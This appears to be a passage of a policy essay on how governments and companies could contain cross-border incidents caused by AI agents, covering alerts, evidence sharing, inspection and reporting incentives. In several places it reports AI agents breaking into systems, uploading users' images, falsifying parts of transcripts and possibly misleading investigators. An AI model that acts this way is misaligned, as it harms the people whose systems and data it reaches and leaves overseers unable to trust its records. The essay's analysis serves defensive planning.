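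That argument works only if due diligence is binding, and several governments say it isn't. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a survey by two lawyers that found 27 of NATO's 32 members had stated a position on cyber operations, either individually or through the EU. Most treat due diligence as a duty, but the United Kingdom and the United States do not think it has become one in cyberspace. *Scenario 06*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE), lists the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and New Zealand among states that have described it as a voluntary norm.

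The American position matters most here because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies. A protocol would do better to include a plain promise to confirm alerts and take feasible steps than to rely on a duty the United States does not accept.

Governments also disagree about when a remote operation breaks international law. Most NATO members treat sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can violate, at least if the effects are substantial, while Britain treats it as a guiding principle. They might therefore disagree about whether a brief remote pause that damages nothing needs a legal excuse. The official who carried it out could still be committing a crime under Irish law.

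States disagree about the conditions for countermeasures. Chatham House notes that the United States and Singapore questioned some of them while the Commission was drafting its articles. According to Delerue, Estonia became the first state to argue publicly, in 2019, that countries not directly injured may take countermeasures in cyberspace to support the victim. France disagrees. The outcome of this dispute could determine whether a small state without the skills to act alone has any countermeasures available.

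A new edition of the Tallinn Manual will cover several of these disputes. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) said that publication was planned for 2027 and that the manual would be academic work, not law. Responders can't wait for lawyers to agree, which is another reason to exchange plans that give consent in advance.

### Keeping the cause open in alerts and talks

The first message has no field for theories about blame, but its wording can still imply one. "Four addresses at an Irish cloud host are sending 40 times our usual traffic" is neutral. "An Irish agent is attacking us" makes at least two claims that Tokyo cannot support. "Rogue agent" isn't neutral either, because it implies that nobody gave the order.

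Later updates can give a separate confidence level for each of the five questions. Three hours into the incident, Japan might be over 95% sure of the addresses and 60–80% sure of the operator, but have no estimate of whether anyone instructed the agent. "No estimate" is better than "50%", which readers could mistake for the result of an investigation. Japan can leave the question about a state marked "not assessed" for as long as it likes.

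Different people should discuss containment and blame, through separate channels. The convenor's calls would cover what is acting, what it can reach and who can stop it. If an official asks on a call whether Brazil will pay compensation, the convenor can refer the question to the diplomats. Similarly, under international aviation rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and courts deal with blame separately.

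Stopping an incident can never be completely separated from assigning responsibility for it, because the log that helps responders stop an agent may also help convict its operator. A company's lawyers may therefore tell its engineers to say very little. To address this, the disclaimer in each confirmation should also cover pausing a machine or saving a log, and states should decide in advance what courts may do with material that a company shares to stop an incident.

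### What an agent identifier can prove

Responders could find an agent's operator faster if the agent attached an identifier to its requests. An agent identifier is a label with a digital signature that others can check. The recipient of a request looks up the label in a register to find the operator and an emergency contact. With such a label, the Japanese firm might have reached the retailer in Brazil within minutes, without waiting for the Irish host to search its customer records.

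Standards for tracing AI agents are at an early stage. In July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched a group on trust and identity for people and agents with the backing of 54 governments, Biometric Update reports. The union's security committee increased its work items on agents from eight to 25 in a year. The standards can specify how to check an agent's identity and what records it must leave, but governments will have to decide who must comply and what happens to those who don't.

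A valid label shows only that somebody used the right key. A hijacked agent keeps its label, and an attacker might choose a well-labelled agent to cast suspicion on its operator. An agent that logs in with a stolen password looks like the password's owner. People who run a downloaded model can leave the label off. The thousands of names that OpenAI's agents chose on DseWiki did not identify anyone.

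Identifiers will work best for accidents, since an honest operator has good reason to label its agents. Websites could encourage labelling by slowing down unlabelled automated visitors. But a missing label doesn't prove bad intent, particularly while few agents have one.

### Mistaking an accident for an attack

In February 1998, while the United States was considering air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into hundreds of computers, including American military ones. Officials suspected Iraq because of the timing and because some of the traffic came through the Middle East. Investigators eventually traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had advised them.

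An agent could create the same impression without a human intruder by breaking into a power company during a diplomatic crisis to finish an unrelated task. The US–China channel would help then if it can carry a message before either side knows the cause.

The response can be misread too. Yazdinejad and colleagues warn that if an automatic defence isolates part of one country's power grid and disrupts a neighbour's, the neighbour may see this as hostile, even though no official chose to do it. Such defences can also change the situation before diplomats have spoken. The notice accompanying an automatic block should therefore state what the block is meant to stop.

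Even an early notice can fail to reach the people who need it. Norway told Russia weeks ahead that it would launch a research rocket in January 1995, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. Aides brought President Yeltsin the case used to authorise a nuclear strike before the crews saw that the rocket was heading elsewhere. A foreign ministry that receives word of an agent incident must pass it to the people monitoring the networks.

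The opposite mistake is to treat a real attack as an accident. A state could order an agent to break into a rival's systems and then claim that the agent had exceeded its instructions. Attackers already plant misleading evidence. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces pointing to North Korea, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Chatham House (2026) finds that international law has important limits in constraining and punishing groups that carry out cyber operations for states, and agents give these states another way to deny responsibility.

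Neutral wording would do harm if it became a reason not to investigate. An alert should say "cause unknown" instead of "accident", and intelligence agencies and police should start investigating at once, separately from the containment calls. Responders should not discuss their next defensive moves on any call that a suspected state can join. They can share the addresses to block with everyone and use a smaller group to discuss how they found them.

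Asking a state to take an easy, reversible step can provide some evidence about its intent. Suppose responders think there is a 10% chance that a state is behind an agent running on its territory, and they ask it to copy and pause the machines. If a guilty state would refuse 60% of the time and an innocent one 20%, because it fears disrupting a hospital or wants to hide unrelated secrets, a refusal raises the chance of guilt to 25%. Agreement lowers it to about 5%, and the machines stop whether the state was guilty or not. At 25%, the other governments would have good reason to leave that state out of the smaller group, but nowhere near enough evidence to accuse it publicly.

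## Sharing evidence that cannot be handed over in full

A responder can ask a suspected state to pause some machines without seeing any of that state's records. Finding the agent's other targets is harder, because companies and agencies abroad hold most of the logs and often cannot or will not share them. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts on what would most improve AI security. They ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second for importance but only sixth for cost-effectiveness, perhaps because they expected it to be difficult.

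### What responders want and why holders refuse

| Evidence | What it would tell responders | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the agent's actions | What it did and which systems it reached | Personal data; fear of liability |
| Prompts and the model's written reasoning | Whether anyone instructed it | Customers' data; trade secrets |
| Model version | Who else runs the same faulty model | Trade secrets, especially for unreleased models |
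| Credentials it used | What to revoke, and where | A copy could leak; police may need it as evidence |
| Network traces | Which machines it contacted | Privacy law; classification, if an intelligence agency collected them |

Privacy law protects people uninvolved in the incident, whose data can appear even in test records. Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei* reports 53 cases in which OpenAI's agents uploaded ChatGPT users' images to outside hosting services. OpenAI said it had separated the images from the users' accounts beforehand, but a photograph can identify somebody without an account name. EU law also restricts sending personal data abroad, and few lawyers will confirm in the first hour of an incident that one of its exceptions applies.

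An intelligence agency usually cares more about protecting its method than protecting the fact it learned. If it found an address by listening to a foreign ministry, sharing the address may do no harm, but explaining where it came from would end the listening. In criminal cases, prosecutors may forbid a company to pass on evidence, and a court may reject material that arrived informally from another country's security team. Sending evidence formally between governments often takes months.

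Fear of liability may be the strongest obstacle to companies sharing evidence. On 3 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general told the company that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports another. Legal 500 warns that an agent's instructions, permissions and logs may become evidence against the company that built or deployed it.

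### Labels and releasable summaries

The simplest technique is to send the information with a label that limits who else may see it. Security teams already do this with the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains. The table applies the protocol's labels to Japan's alert about the price-monitoring agent, using the definitions in CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022).

| Label | Who may see the information | Effect on Japan's alert to Ireland |
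|---|---|---|
| RED | The individual recipients | The duty officer cannot tell even a colleague |
| AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation | Colleagues can help, but the cloud host cannot see it |
| AMBER | The organisation and its clients, if they need to know | The officer can tell the host |
| GREEN | The wider community, but not the public | Any cybersecurity team can read it |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Newspapers can print it |

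Japan wanted only national responders and the cloud host to see its alert, which corresponds to AMBER+STRICT with a note that permits sharing with the host. Plain AMBER would let all 29 recipients forward it to companies in their own countries. Even under AMBER+STRICT, a recipient may use the information to protect outsiders without showing it to them. For example, Ireland's responder could add the four addresses to a filter it runs for hospitals.

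A Traffic Light Protocol label limits who else may see a message, but the recipient still learns everything in it. The label isn't legally binding and doesn't override freedom-of-information laws. It also isn't evidence that the information is true, although a RED message may seem more reliable because it looks secret. CISA tells call participants to treat anything unlabelled as CLEAR, so the convenor should announce a stricter default at the start of every call. For written messages, *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) version 2* (2023), from Luxembourg's computer emergency team CIRCL, recommends labelling each line when the limits differ, so that a sender can release an address widely while restricting the victim's name to a few people.

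If the information is too secret to send under any label, its owner can write a releasable summary, which American intelligence agencies call a tearline. According to a US directive that FAS (2012) quotes, a tearline gives the substance of a secret report without identifying its sources and methods. For example, a secret report might record that an employee of a cloud host saw an agent fetch instructions from a certain address. The summary would read: "Block this address. The agent probably gets its instructions there (70–85%)."

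The recipient learns what to do without learning that the employee exists. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), a directive from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, requires that such a summary never contradict the secret version. But a consistent summary can still mislead by leaving out that the employee has been wrong twice before. A short description of the source, such as "one person with direct access, unconfirmed", would help. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires sourcing information in every version an agency distributes, with some exceptions. The recipient still can't check any of it, so its trust in the summary depends mostly on how often that agency has been right before.

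### Saving records and fixing their content

A responder can ask a company to save data before anyone settles who may read it. The request specifies the machines or accounts and the period it covers. The company copies the data and confirms what it has saved. Any demand to see the content comes later, through the courts or a treaty. Under the Budapest Convention, an order to preserve data can last up to 90 days, and a country may allow renewals. Countries must also be able to make whoever holds the data keep the order secret, so that a suspect doesn't hear of it.

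The convention has separate articles on preserving data, disclosing traffic data and obtaining content, according to the Council of Europe's list. Traffic data records which machines communicated and when. If it shows that a company in a third country carried the communication, the country holding the data must quickly disclose enough to identify that company. Investigators can then ask that company to save its logs before they expire.

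At first the requester learns only that the data still exists, and the requester can easily assume that the holder saved more than it did. In its first alert, Japan reported that the traffic began at 02:10, but it later corrected this to 01:40. A request based on the first alert would have missed the first half-hour. It is safer to ask for several extra hours on either side of the reported period.

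Saved records can also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues estimated that agents had falsified parts of over 7% of the transcripts from the OpenAI incident. The falsifications they found were all small tests and easy to spot, but most of the transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity. A responder should ask for a second set of records from somewhere the agent could not reach, such as the host's network equipment.

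The attorneys general's letter was itself a preservation request. It listed 11 categories, most of them beginning "All materials relating in any way to", and warned of court sanctions if OpenAI failed to save them. That breadth suits a possible lawsuit, but if a responder wrote like this during an overnight incident, the legal department would handle the reply. An engineer on duty could act on a narrower request, such as "please copy these four machines; this implies no fault".

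The holder can publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the file of saved records in the incident record, so that others can later check that nobody has changed the file. Until the holder releases the file, outsiders learn only that it existed by the time the hash was published. But if the file contained only a person's name, a reader could calculate the hash of every likely name and find the match. The holder can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before calculating the hash, and revealing the number only when it releases the file.

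With a little more work, a holder can later prove one line of a log without showing the rest. It adds a random number to each line and calculates a fingerprint for each. It then joins the fingerprints in pairs, calculates a new fingerprint for each pair, and repeats this until only one remains. It publishes that final fingerprint. To prove one line in a log of a million, it reveals the line, its random number and about 20 intermediate fingerprints, because each round of pairing halves the number of fingerprints and about 20 rounds reduce a million to one. This could let a company show a court the theft of one credential without exposing its customers. It doesn't show whether the log was complete and honest when the holder calculated the fingerprints. A company could edit its log first and publish a valid fingerprint of the edited version.

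### Asking questions and comparing lists

A responder often needs only the answer to a specific question, not the whole log. For example, it could ask a provider, "Did any session on your models contact these four addresses between 01:00 and 04:00 UTC?" The provider searches its own records and replies without handing over prompts, customers' names or the model's reasoning. However, the provider learns what the responder is investigating.

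"No" is the answer most likely to mislead, because it may mean that the provider searched everything, searched only one region, or recently deleted the relevant logs. OpenAI's statement to Australia that it had found no evidence of access to credentials turned out to be wrong. The provider should therefore state which records it searched and which it could not. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, raised a related problem in a letter to Anthropic. The company had said that its production safeguards would have prevented its July incidents, but nobody outside the company can test that claim while it withholds the logs.

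A responder can test the provider's search by asking about events it already knows about. Suppose Japan mixes ten requests that its own systems recorded with other questions, and asks whether the provider can find each one. If the provider's search misses 20% of events at random, the chance that it finds all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so Japan would notice the gap about 89% of the time. The test won't work if the provider can tell which questions are tests, or if its search misses only a kind of event that Japan did not include.

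Answers can also reveal more than the holder intended. If 12 accounts contacted the addresses and 11 of them are outside Brazil, anyone with both totals can infer that exactly one is in Brazil. The holder could refuse questions about such small groups, but responders may need to find that one account.

Comparing lists is harder because both sides have information to protect. Suppose Japan and Brazil each have a list of accounts that an agent has taken over, and want to know which accounts appear on both lists without revealing the others. Exchanging fingerprints would not keep the accounts secret, since Brazil could calculate the fingerprint of every email address it knows and look for matches on Japan's list.

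**Private set intersection** avoids this. Both sides use the same public rule to turn each account into a number. Each side then picks a secret number, raises its account numbers to that power and keeps only the remainder after dividing by an agreed prime. They exchange the results, apply their own secret power to the numbers they receive, and return the new numbers in the same order. The result is the same whichever power is applied first, so an account on both lists ends up as the same number.

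In this example the prime is 47, Japan's secret number is 3 and Brazil's is 5.

| Account and list | Starting number | After its owner's secret power | After both powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Japan | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| B, Japan | 4 | 17 | 34 |
| B, Brazil | 4 | 37 | 34 |
| C, Brazil | 16 | 6 | 28 |

Only 34 appears on both lists, so both countries learn that they share account B. Japan also learns that Brazil has one other account, but it can't get from 6 back to account C without Brazil's secret number. With a prime as small as 47, Japan could try every possibility, so real systems use numbers far too large for that.

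The method assumes that both sides enter honest lists. Brazil could add the accounts of 10,000 Japanese officials to its list to see which of them the agent had compromised. Limiting the length of each list makes this harder, and publishing a fingerprint of the list beforehand makes cheating easier to prove later. A spelling difference can hide a real match, and a match proves only that both lists contain the account, which one side may have listed by mistake.

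If companies automatically compared lists of suspicious identifiers every day, they would rely less on the kind of luck that connected OpenAI and Hugging Face in July, because they might find a match without first suspecting each other. In July, this would have helped only if OpenAI's monitoring had put the right identifiers on its list.

### Inspection by an outsider

Someone both sides accept can read the records and publish only conclusions. The best recent test of this is the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI agreed to on 29 July 2026. The three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, at first for two days and eventually for six, and published their report on 26 August.

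OpenAI kept a good deal of control over the investigation. It set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the published report. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intruders got, or whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The investigators could request data and talk to staff, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts in such investigations to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

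The investigators started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can easily miss agents that refused to take part. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. The investigators then checked whether the collection was complete, which was probably the most valuable step in the inspection because it meant they didn't have to trust the company's selection. They chose 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the action behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board.

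The private report contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The published version contains 30, the limit OpenAI set to protect its trade secrets. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. But Senator Josh Hawley complained that the company had "redacted many important details" about the incident, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Both could be right, since details that don't affect the seven questions may still be important to Hawley.

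The three investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the intrusion. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. They admit that while drafting and negotiating redactions, they were aware that a harsh experience might discourage other companies from inviting inspectors, but they stand by their conclusions.

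In a letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026) objected that six days of supervised access for hand-picked investigators is not public release. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) confirms that the company did not give Congress the logs. *The Crowd in the Machine* describes the fullest set of records as sealed, and there is no clear public sign that OpenAI has released it since. Casar is right, but the public still learned much more from the inspection than it would have from a press release, and publishing everything could have exposed personal data and attack methods.

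An inspection between rival states would need stricter terms. The company should not choose the inspectors, the sample or the period alone. Each government could name one inspector, and those two could choose a third. Before the inspectors arrive, the company could publish a fingerprint of the full set of records, so that a court can later confirm it has the same files. The company can still redact records if the inspectors may say what kind of information is missing and whether the gap affects their answer. Similarly, when one state demands an inspection of another under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, but it must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in some other way.

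### Two reports from one source

When responders share conclusions instead of evidence, they may count the same evidence twice. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent is inside a port's control system, and Japan then reports that it is. Such a report is six times as likely if the agent is there as if it is not, so it multiplies the odds by six, from 1:9 to 6:9. This raises the probability to 40%.

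An hour later, Brazil sends a similar report. If it is independent, the odds rise to 36 to 9, and the probability to 80%. But if both countries heard the claim from the same company, Brazil's report adds no new evidence and the probability should stay at 40%.

Counting one source twice can change what responders do. Suppose wrongly pausing four machines does 2 units of harm, while a needed pause prevents 50. By the formula for alerts, F / (F + L), the pause is worthwhile if the probability that it is needed is above about 4%, so responders should pause the machines at either 40% or 80%. Pausing a popular model worldwide might do 60 units of harm if unnecessary, which raises the threshold to about 55%. At 40% the model should keep running, but responders who double-counted the source would estimate 80% and pause it.

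A source tag keeps readers from counting the same source twice without revealing who it is. Whoever first receives the information assigns its source a random code, such as K7Q2, and attaches it to every claim that depends on that source. Anyone who repeats, translates or summarises the claim must copy the code. If reports from Japan and Brazil both carry K7Q2, readers know to count them once, but only the first recipient knows whom the code represents. Each incident gets a new code so that readers can't track a source over the years.

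But two agencies may unknowingly use the same informant and give him different codes. A company may also send one log to two governments, and it should then assign the code itself. Agencies could check for shared informants by private set intersection, though many would refuse to enter their sources into such a system. Until someone has checked, responders should assume that two unconfirmed reports of the same fact may come from one source. CIRCL's version of the Traffic Light Protocol has an extra tag that hides who provided the information. Readers can't tell from the tag whether they have heard from that source before, so it would work best together with a code.

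Published accounts have the same weakness. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, and *The Crowd in the Machine*, Legal 500 and Casar all repeat that number. OpenAI's report also drew partly on the investigation. Agreement among these documents doesn't make the count more certain.

### How much evidence containment needs

No single technique is fast, secret and easy to check, so responders have to combine several. The times below are rough estimates and assume the evidence holder is willing to help.

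| Technique | Time | What the recipient must take on trust | What it can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled message | Minutes | That others will respect the label | All the content it receives |
| Releasable summary | Hours, for approval | The author's judgement | Almost nothing |
| Preservation request | Minutes to hours | That the holder saved everything relevant | The records, if it later gets access |
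| Questions to the holder | Hours | That the search was thorough | Known events |
| Published fingerprint | Minutes | That the file was honest to begin with | Any later change |
| Private set intersection | Minutes, once both have the software | That both lists are honest | The matches, against its own records |
| Outside inspection | Days to weeks | The inspectors' competence and independence | The published reasoning |

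In the first hour, a responder can send a labelled alert and ask holders to save their logs and publish fingerprints. Questions and list comparisons can follow the same day. An inspection that takes four weeks, as OpenAI's did, comes too late to contain the incident, but it can help decide whether a restart is safe and who was at fault.

A short, reversible measure needs very little of this evidence. An ordinary alert is enough if it names something the recipient can look up, such as an address or account, and carries a source tag. The prompts and the model's reasoning can come later. Japan doesn't have to prove its claim to Ireland, because the Irish host can check whether its own four machines are sending 40 times the usual traffic.

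OpenAI requires even less evidence to pause its own research. Constantin reports that its responders pause the activity after an automated alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That suits a test that can easily resume the next day. Before pausing a hospital's service, a provider would need at least to check its own logs and call the hospital. Before pausing a whole model, it should also have a second source with a different tag or a match in its own records. Nobody should delete machines or data until investigators have secured a copy and a court or the owner has agreed, because a later inspection could not undo a mistaken deletion.

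## Why governments and companies would report, and how to test that they do

Every way of sharing evidence depends on somebody admitting there is an incident, and whoever admits it first is usually worse off for doing so. A provider that reports its own agent may face lawsuits and lose customers to a competitor that kept quiet about the same problem. A government that reports may prompt other countries to restrict its companies' models. Most of the benefit of reporting goes to others, who gain time to protect themselves.

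Mengesha expects this mix of concentrated burdens and scattered benefits to lead to free-riding, and expects companies to resist any rule that doesn't bind their competitors equally. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a December 2025 meeting in London where 36 experts found no single remedy adequate. Purely voluntary systems miss serious harms, while purely mandatory ones tend to produce poor reports that companies write only to comply.

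### When mutual reporting can last

Suppose two countries deal with each other over many rounds, and each has one incident per round that the other would want to know about. Reporting it makes the sender worse off by c and the recipient better off by b. In a single round, neither would report, because the sender would lose c and gain nothing. Over many rounds, each can report for as long as the other does and stop for good after the first missed report.

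Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a country gives to the next round compared with this one. If both always report, each gains b − c per round, which adds up to (b − c)/(1 − δ). A country that stays silent gains b in that round, because the other has still reported, and nothing afterwards. Reporting is at least as good if:

(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which rearranges to δ ≥ c/b

With c = 2 and b = 5, the weight δ must be at least 0.4 for mutual reporting to last. Penalties, publicity and rivalry raise c, while confidential channels and legal protection lower it. If c exceeds b, mutual reporting cannot last, however patient the two sides are. The weight δ falls when a government expects to lose office soon or doubts that the arrangement will survive.

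The formula assumes that the other side always discovers an unreported incident. In the Medicare case, however, Australia learned of the access only because OpenAI reported it. If the other side discovers an unreported incident with probability q, the condition becomes δ ≥ c/(c + q(b − c)). The table shows the weight δ each country then needs, with b = 5.

| Cost of a report | Silence always discovered | Discovered half the time | Discovered one time in five |
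|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

When the cost is 2 and the chance of discovery is one in five, halving the cost helps about as much as raising that chance to one in two. Protocol designers can therefore work on whichever is easier to change.

The model also treats the two countries as equals. The United States hosts many of the large providers, so it would probably send more reports than it received. A country that gets one useful report for every two it sends needs a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.4. If it gets only one for every three, it loses by taking part. Smaller countries would have to make up the difference in other ways, for example by saving logs quickly.

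Companies are in a different position because OpenAI, for example, gets no incident reports from Services Australia in return for its own. An opinion piece in Cyber Daily describes the same complaint among Australian infrastructure operators, who report to the government but get little of operational value back. The independent review it discusses recommends a mandatory two-way exchange.

A company without such an exchange compares the cost of reporting, c, with the expected cost of silence, qD, where q is the chance that somebody else exposes the incident and D is the cost to the company if that happens. If c is 2 and q is one in five, reporting costs less than silence only if D is above 10. A fine of 10 for the incident itself further discourages reporting, because it adds 10 to the cost of reporting but only 2 to the expected cost of silence. The fine may still be worth having if it prevents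 incidents. A penalty for concealment adds only to the cost of silence. In 2022 a US jury convicted Uber's former security chief of covering up a breach that exposed the data of 57 million people.

### What happened to countries that reported outbreaks

Public health has dealt with this problem the longest, and its experience is discouraging. South Africa reported a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, to the World Health Organization on 24 November 2021. Within two days Britain, the EU and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that it was being punished for being good at detecting variants. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant was already in Europe when the restrictions began.

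A 1994 plague outbreak in the Indian city of Surat killed fewer than 60 people. Other countries cancelled flights and refused Indian goods, and estimates of India's losses run to about $2 billion.

The International Health Regulations are meant to prevent this. A government that imposes restrictions that go beyond the organisation's advice and significantly disrupt travel or trade must explain its health reasons within 48 hours. The organisation can ask the government to reconsider but can't force it to. These cases show that reporting can be expensive, but not how many later outbreaks went unreported as a result. South Africa reported Omicron even though the precedents were well known.

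For agent incidents, the equivalent of a travel ban is a block on the model or provider named in an alert. Some blocks will be necessary because the agent may still be active. Members could promise to record the reasons for each block in the incident record, set an expiry date, and apply the same measure to any other provider with the same fault. The last promise matters most because it removes the advantage a provider would gain by not reporting the fault.

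### Reporting without blame in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The US aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the office that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports, and it removes the names before anybody else sees them. The regulator also waives the penalty for a pilot who reports within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime or an accident, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years.

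For agent incidents, the important feature is that the office that learns from a report is separate from the office that punishes. But anonymity would be much harder to provide than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, while only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and a responder who has to stop an agent needs to know whose it is.

According to Cyber Daily, Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board examines significant cyber incidents after the response is over, assigns no blame and publishes advice for government and industry. Such reviews can't speed up the first alert, but they may make companies less afraid of what happens after they report an incident.

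### Australia's rapid review

Australia is deciding how to combine a duty to report with protection for those who do. On 24 September 2026, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet began a rapid review of how the country handles AI-driven cyber incidents. The department's *Terms of Reference* cover reporting duties, escalation between agencies and whether existing penalties deter such incidents, and link the review to work on common international standards for reporting.

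The government published 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the main ones. Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour. Recommendation 4 is to explore protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. Recommendation 8 is to consider new offences, including one for AI developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

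The prime minister made the third recommendation sound firmer than it is. He told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting", according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The firm commitment came in a separate announcement the same day. The government promised a law requiring the most advanced AI companies to notify it of incidents rapidly, with a new regulator to enforce it, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The announcement doesn't define "incident" or "rapidly". OpenAI has said it would support mandatory reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

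Companies that report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, but nobody has settled how much. The model is the "limited use" rule in Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024. When a company that has suffered a cyber incident volunteers information to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, agencies generally may not use it to penalise that company, except for crimes. Protection is harder to justify for an AI provider, because the rule was written for victims and the provider would be reporting harm its own agent had done to somebody else.

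Services Australia helped conduct the review, even though the agency's own slow response was part of what needed examining. The government has not published the findings, so other countries can copy the recommendations but can't learn from the mistakes that led to them.

### Does protection let negligence off?

Protecting companies that report incidents could reward a careless company for reporting promptly. In comments relayed by Bot Mutiny, the AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that AI companies are too rich for fines to hurt them and that the people in charge should be criminally liable.

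A parliamentary committee on AI offered a partial answer in its final report, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee would stop regulators from basing penalties on information that a company had to report, but would let them investigate independently and punish what they found. This protection should not cover the company's original logs, or the company could shield its most damaging evidence from regulators by attaching it to the report.

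A regulator that has read a company's report will find it hard to prove that its own investigation didn't rely on that report. Reports should therefore go to a responder with different staff from the regulator's, much as pilots send reports to NASA instead of their regulator. The aviation conditions would also exclude deliberate violations and repeat offenders from protection against penalties. Some negligent companies would still escape a penalty they deserved. Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how many incidents would otherwise stay hidden, which nobody knows.

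The committee also wants evaluators with "employee-like access" to work inside AI companies. In the model, they would raise q, and a company that expects exposure anyway has much less reason to wait. Companies that train models abroad might meet the requirement through the network of AI institutes.

Australia's protection for reports would not bind a court in another country. OpenAI could report to Canberra in confidence and then have the same document used against it in a lawsuit brought by an American state. Members of a protocol would need to agree that a report passed between them keeps the protection it had in the first country. Where national law doesn't allow that, the sender should know before writing the report that the protection may not carry over.

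### States outside the arrangement and false reports

Some states will stay out of the protocol and still hope to receive warnings. Members should send them the alerts they need to stop an agent, because an outbreak that continues in a non-member can return to the members. To discourage free-riding, members should reserve other benefits for themselves, such as detailed analysis, help from foreign experts and a say in the triggers. Taiwan is not a UN member, but its computer emergency teams already belong to FIRST and APCERT, so an alert can reach it through technical channels.

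Permanent exclusion is too harsh a response to silence, which may only mean that a duty officer missed a message. With c = 2 and b = 5, suspending the exchange for two rounds requires a weight of 0.46 to keep both sides reporting, only slightly more than the 0.4 needed when the exchange stops permanently. A one-round suspension requires 0.67. During a suspension, members should withhold only the reserved benefits and keep sending urgent alerts.

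A member might also lie, perhaps to get a rival's provider shut down or to see how others respond. Checking its record of past alerts helps only a little against this. If one in ten of its action alerts has proved real, a 10% chance that the next one is real still justifies pausing four machines under the costs assumed earlier, but it is far below the 55% needed to pause a popular model. But a liar could send true alerts about small incidents for years to prepare for one large lie, which is another reason to require a second source for the most disruptive measures.

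The penalty should apply only to reports that the sender knew were false. Penalizing honest mistakes too would raise c for everybody. A suitable penalty would be to require a second member to sign the offender's action alerts for six months.

### Checking contacts and running exercises

A promise to report is worth little if nobody is ready to act on the report. In 2023, 82% of Australian government entities had an incident response plan, and 69% of those had put it into action at least every two years, according to TechRepublic's *Is Australia's Public Sector Ready for a Major Cyber Security Incident?*. That is about 57% of all entities. Two years before OpenAI's email reached Services Australia, auditors had found the agency's procedures for investigating and responding to cyber incidents only "partly effective" (IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings*).

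The easiest test to run is an unannounced message at a random hour that asks the duty officer to confirm receipt and restate a simple request. With one test a month, an office that passes all 12 in a year could still have a true failure rate as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence. Thirty responders would produce 360 results a year, enough to estimate the network's overall failure rate well but not to show that any one member is reliable.

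In a **tabletop exercise**, people talk through a scenario and say what they would do, while in a **live exercise** they carry out the response. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* describes one of each, held a week apart in Manchester in March 2017. In the tabletop exercise, 108 healthcare responders discussed how to distribute about 400 casualties. In the live exercise, participants rehearsed the response to an attack on the airport in real time, with 187 simulated casualties.

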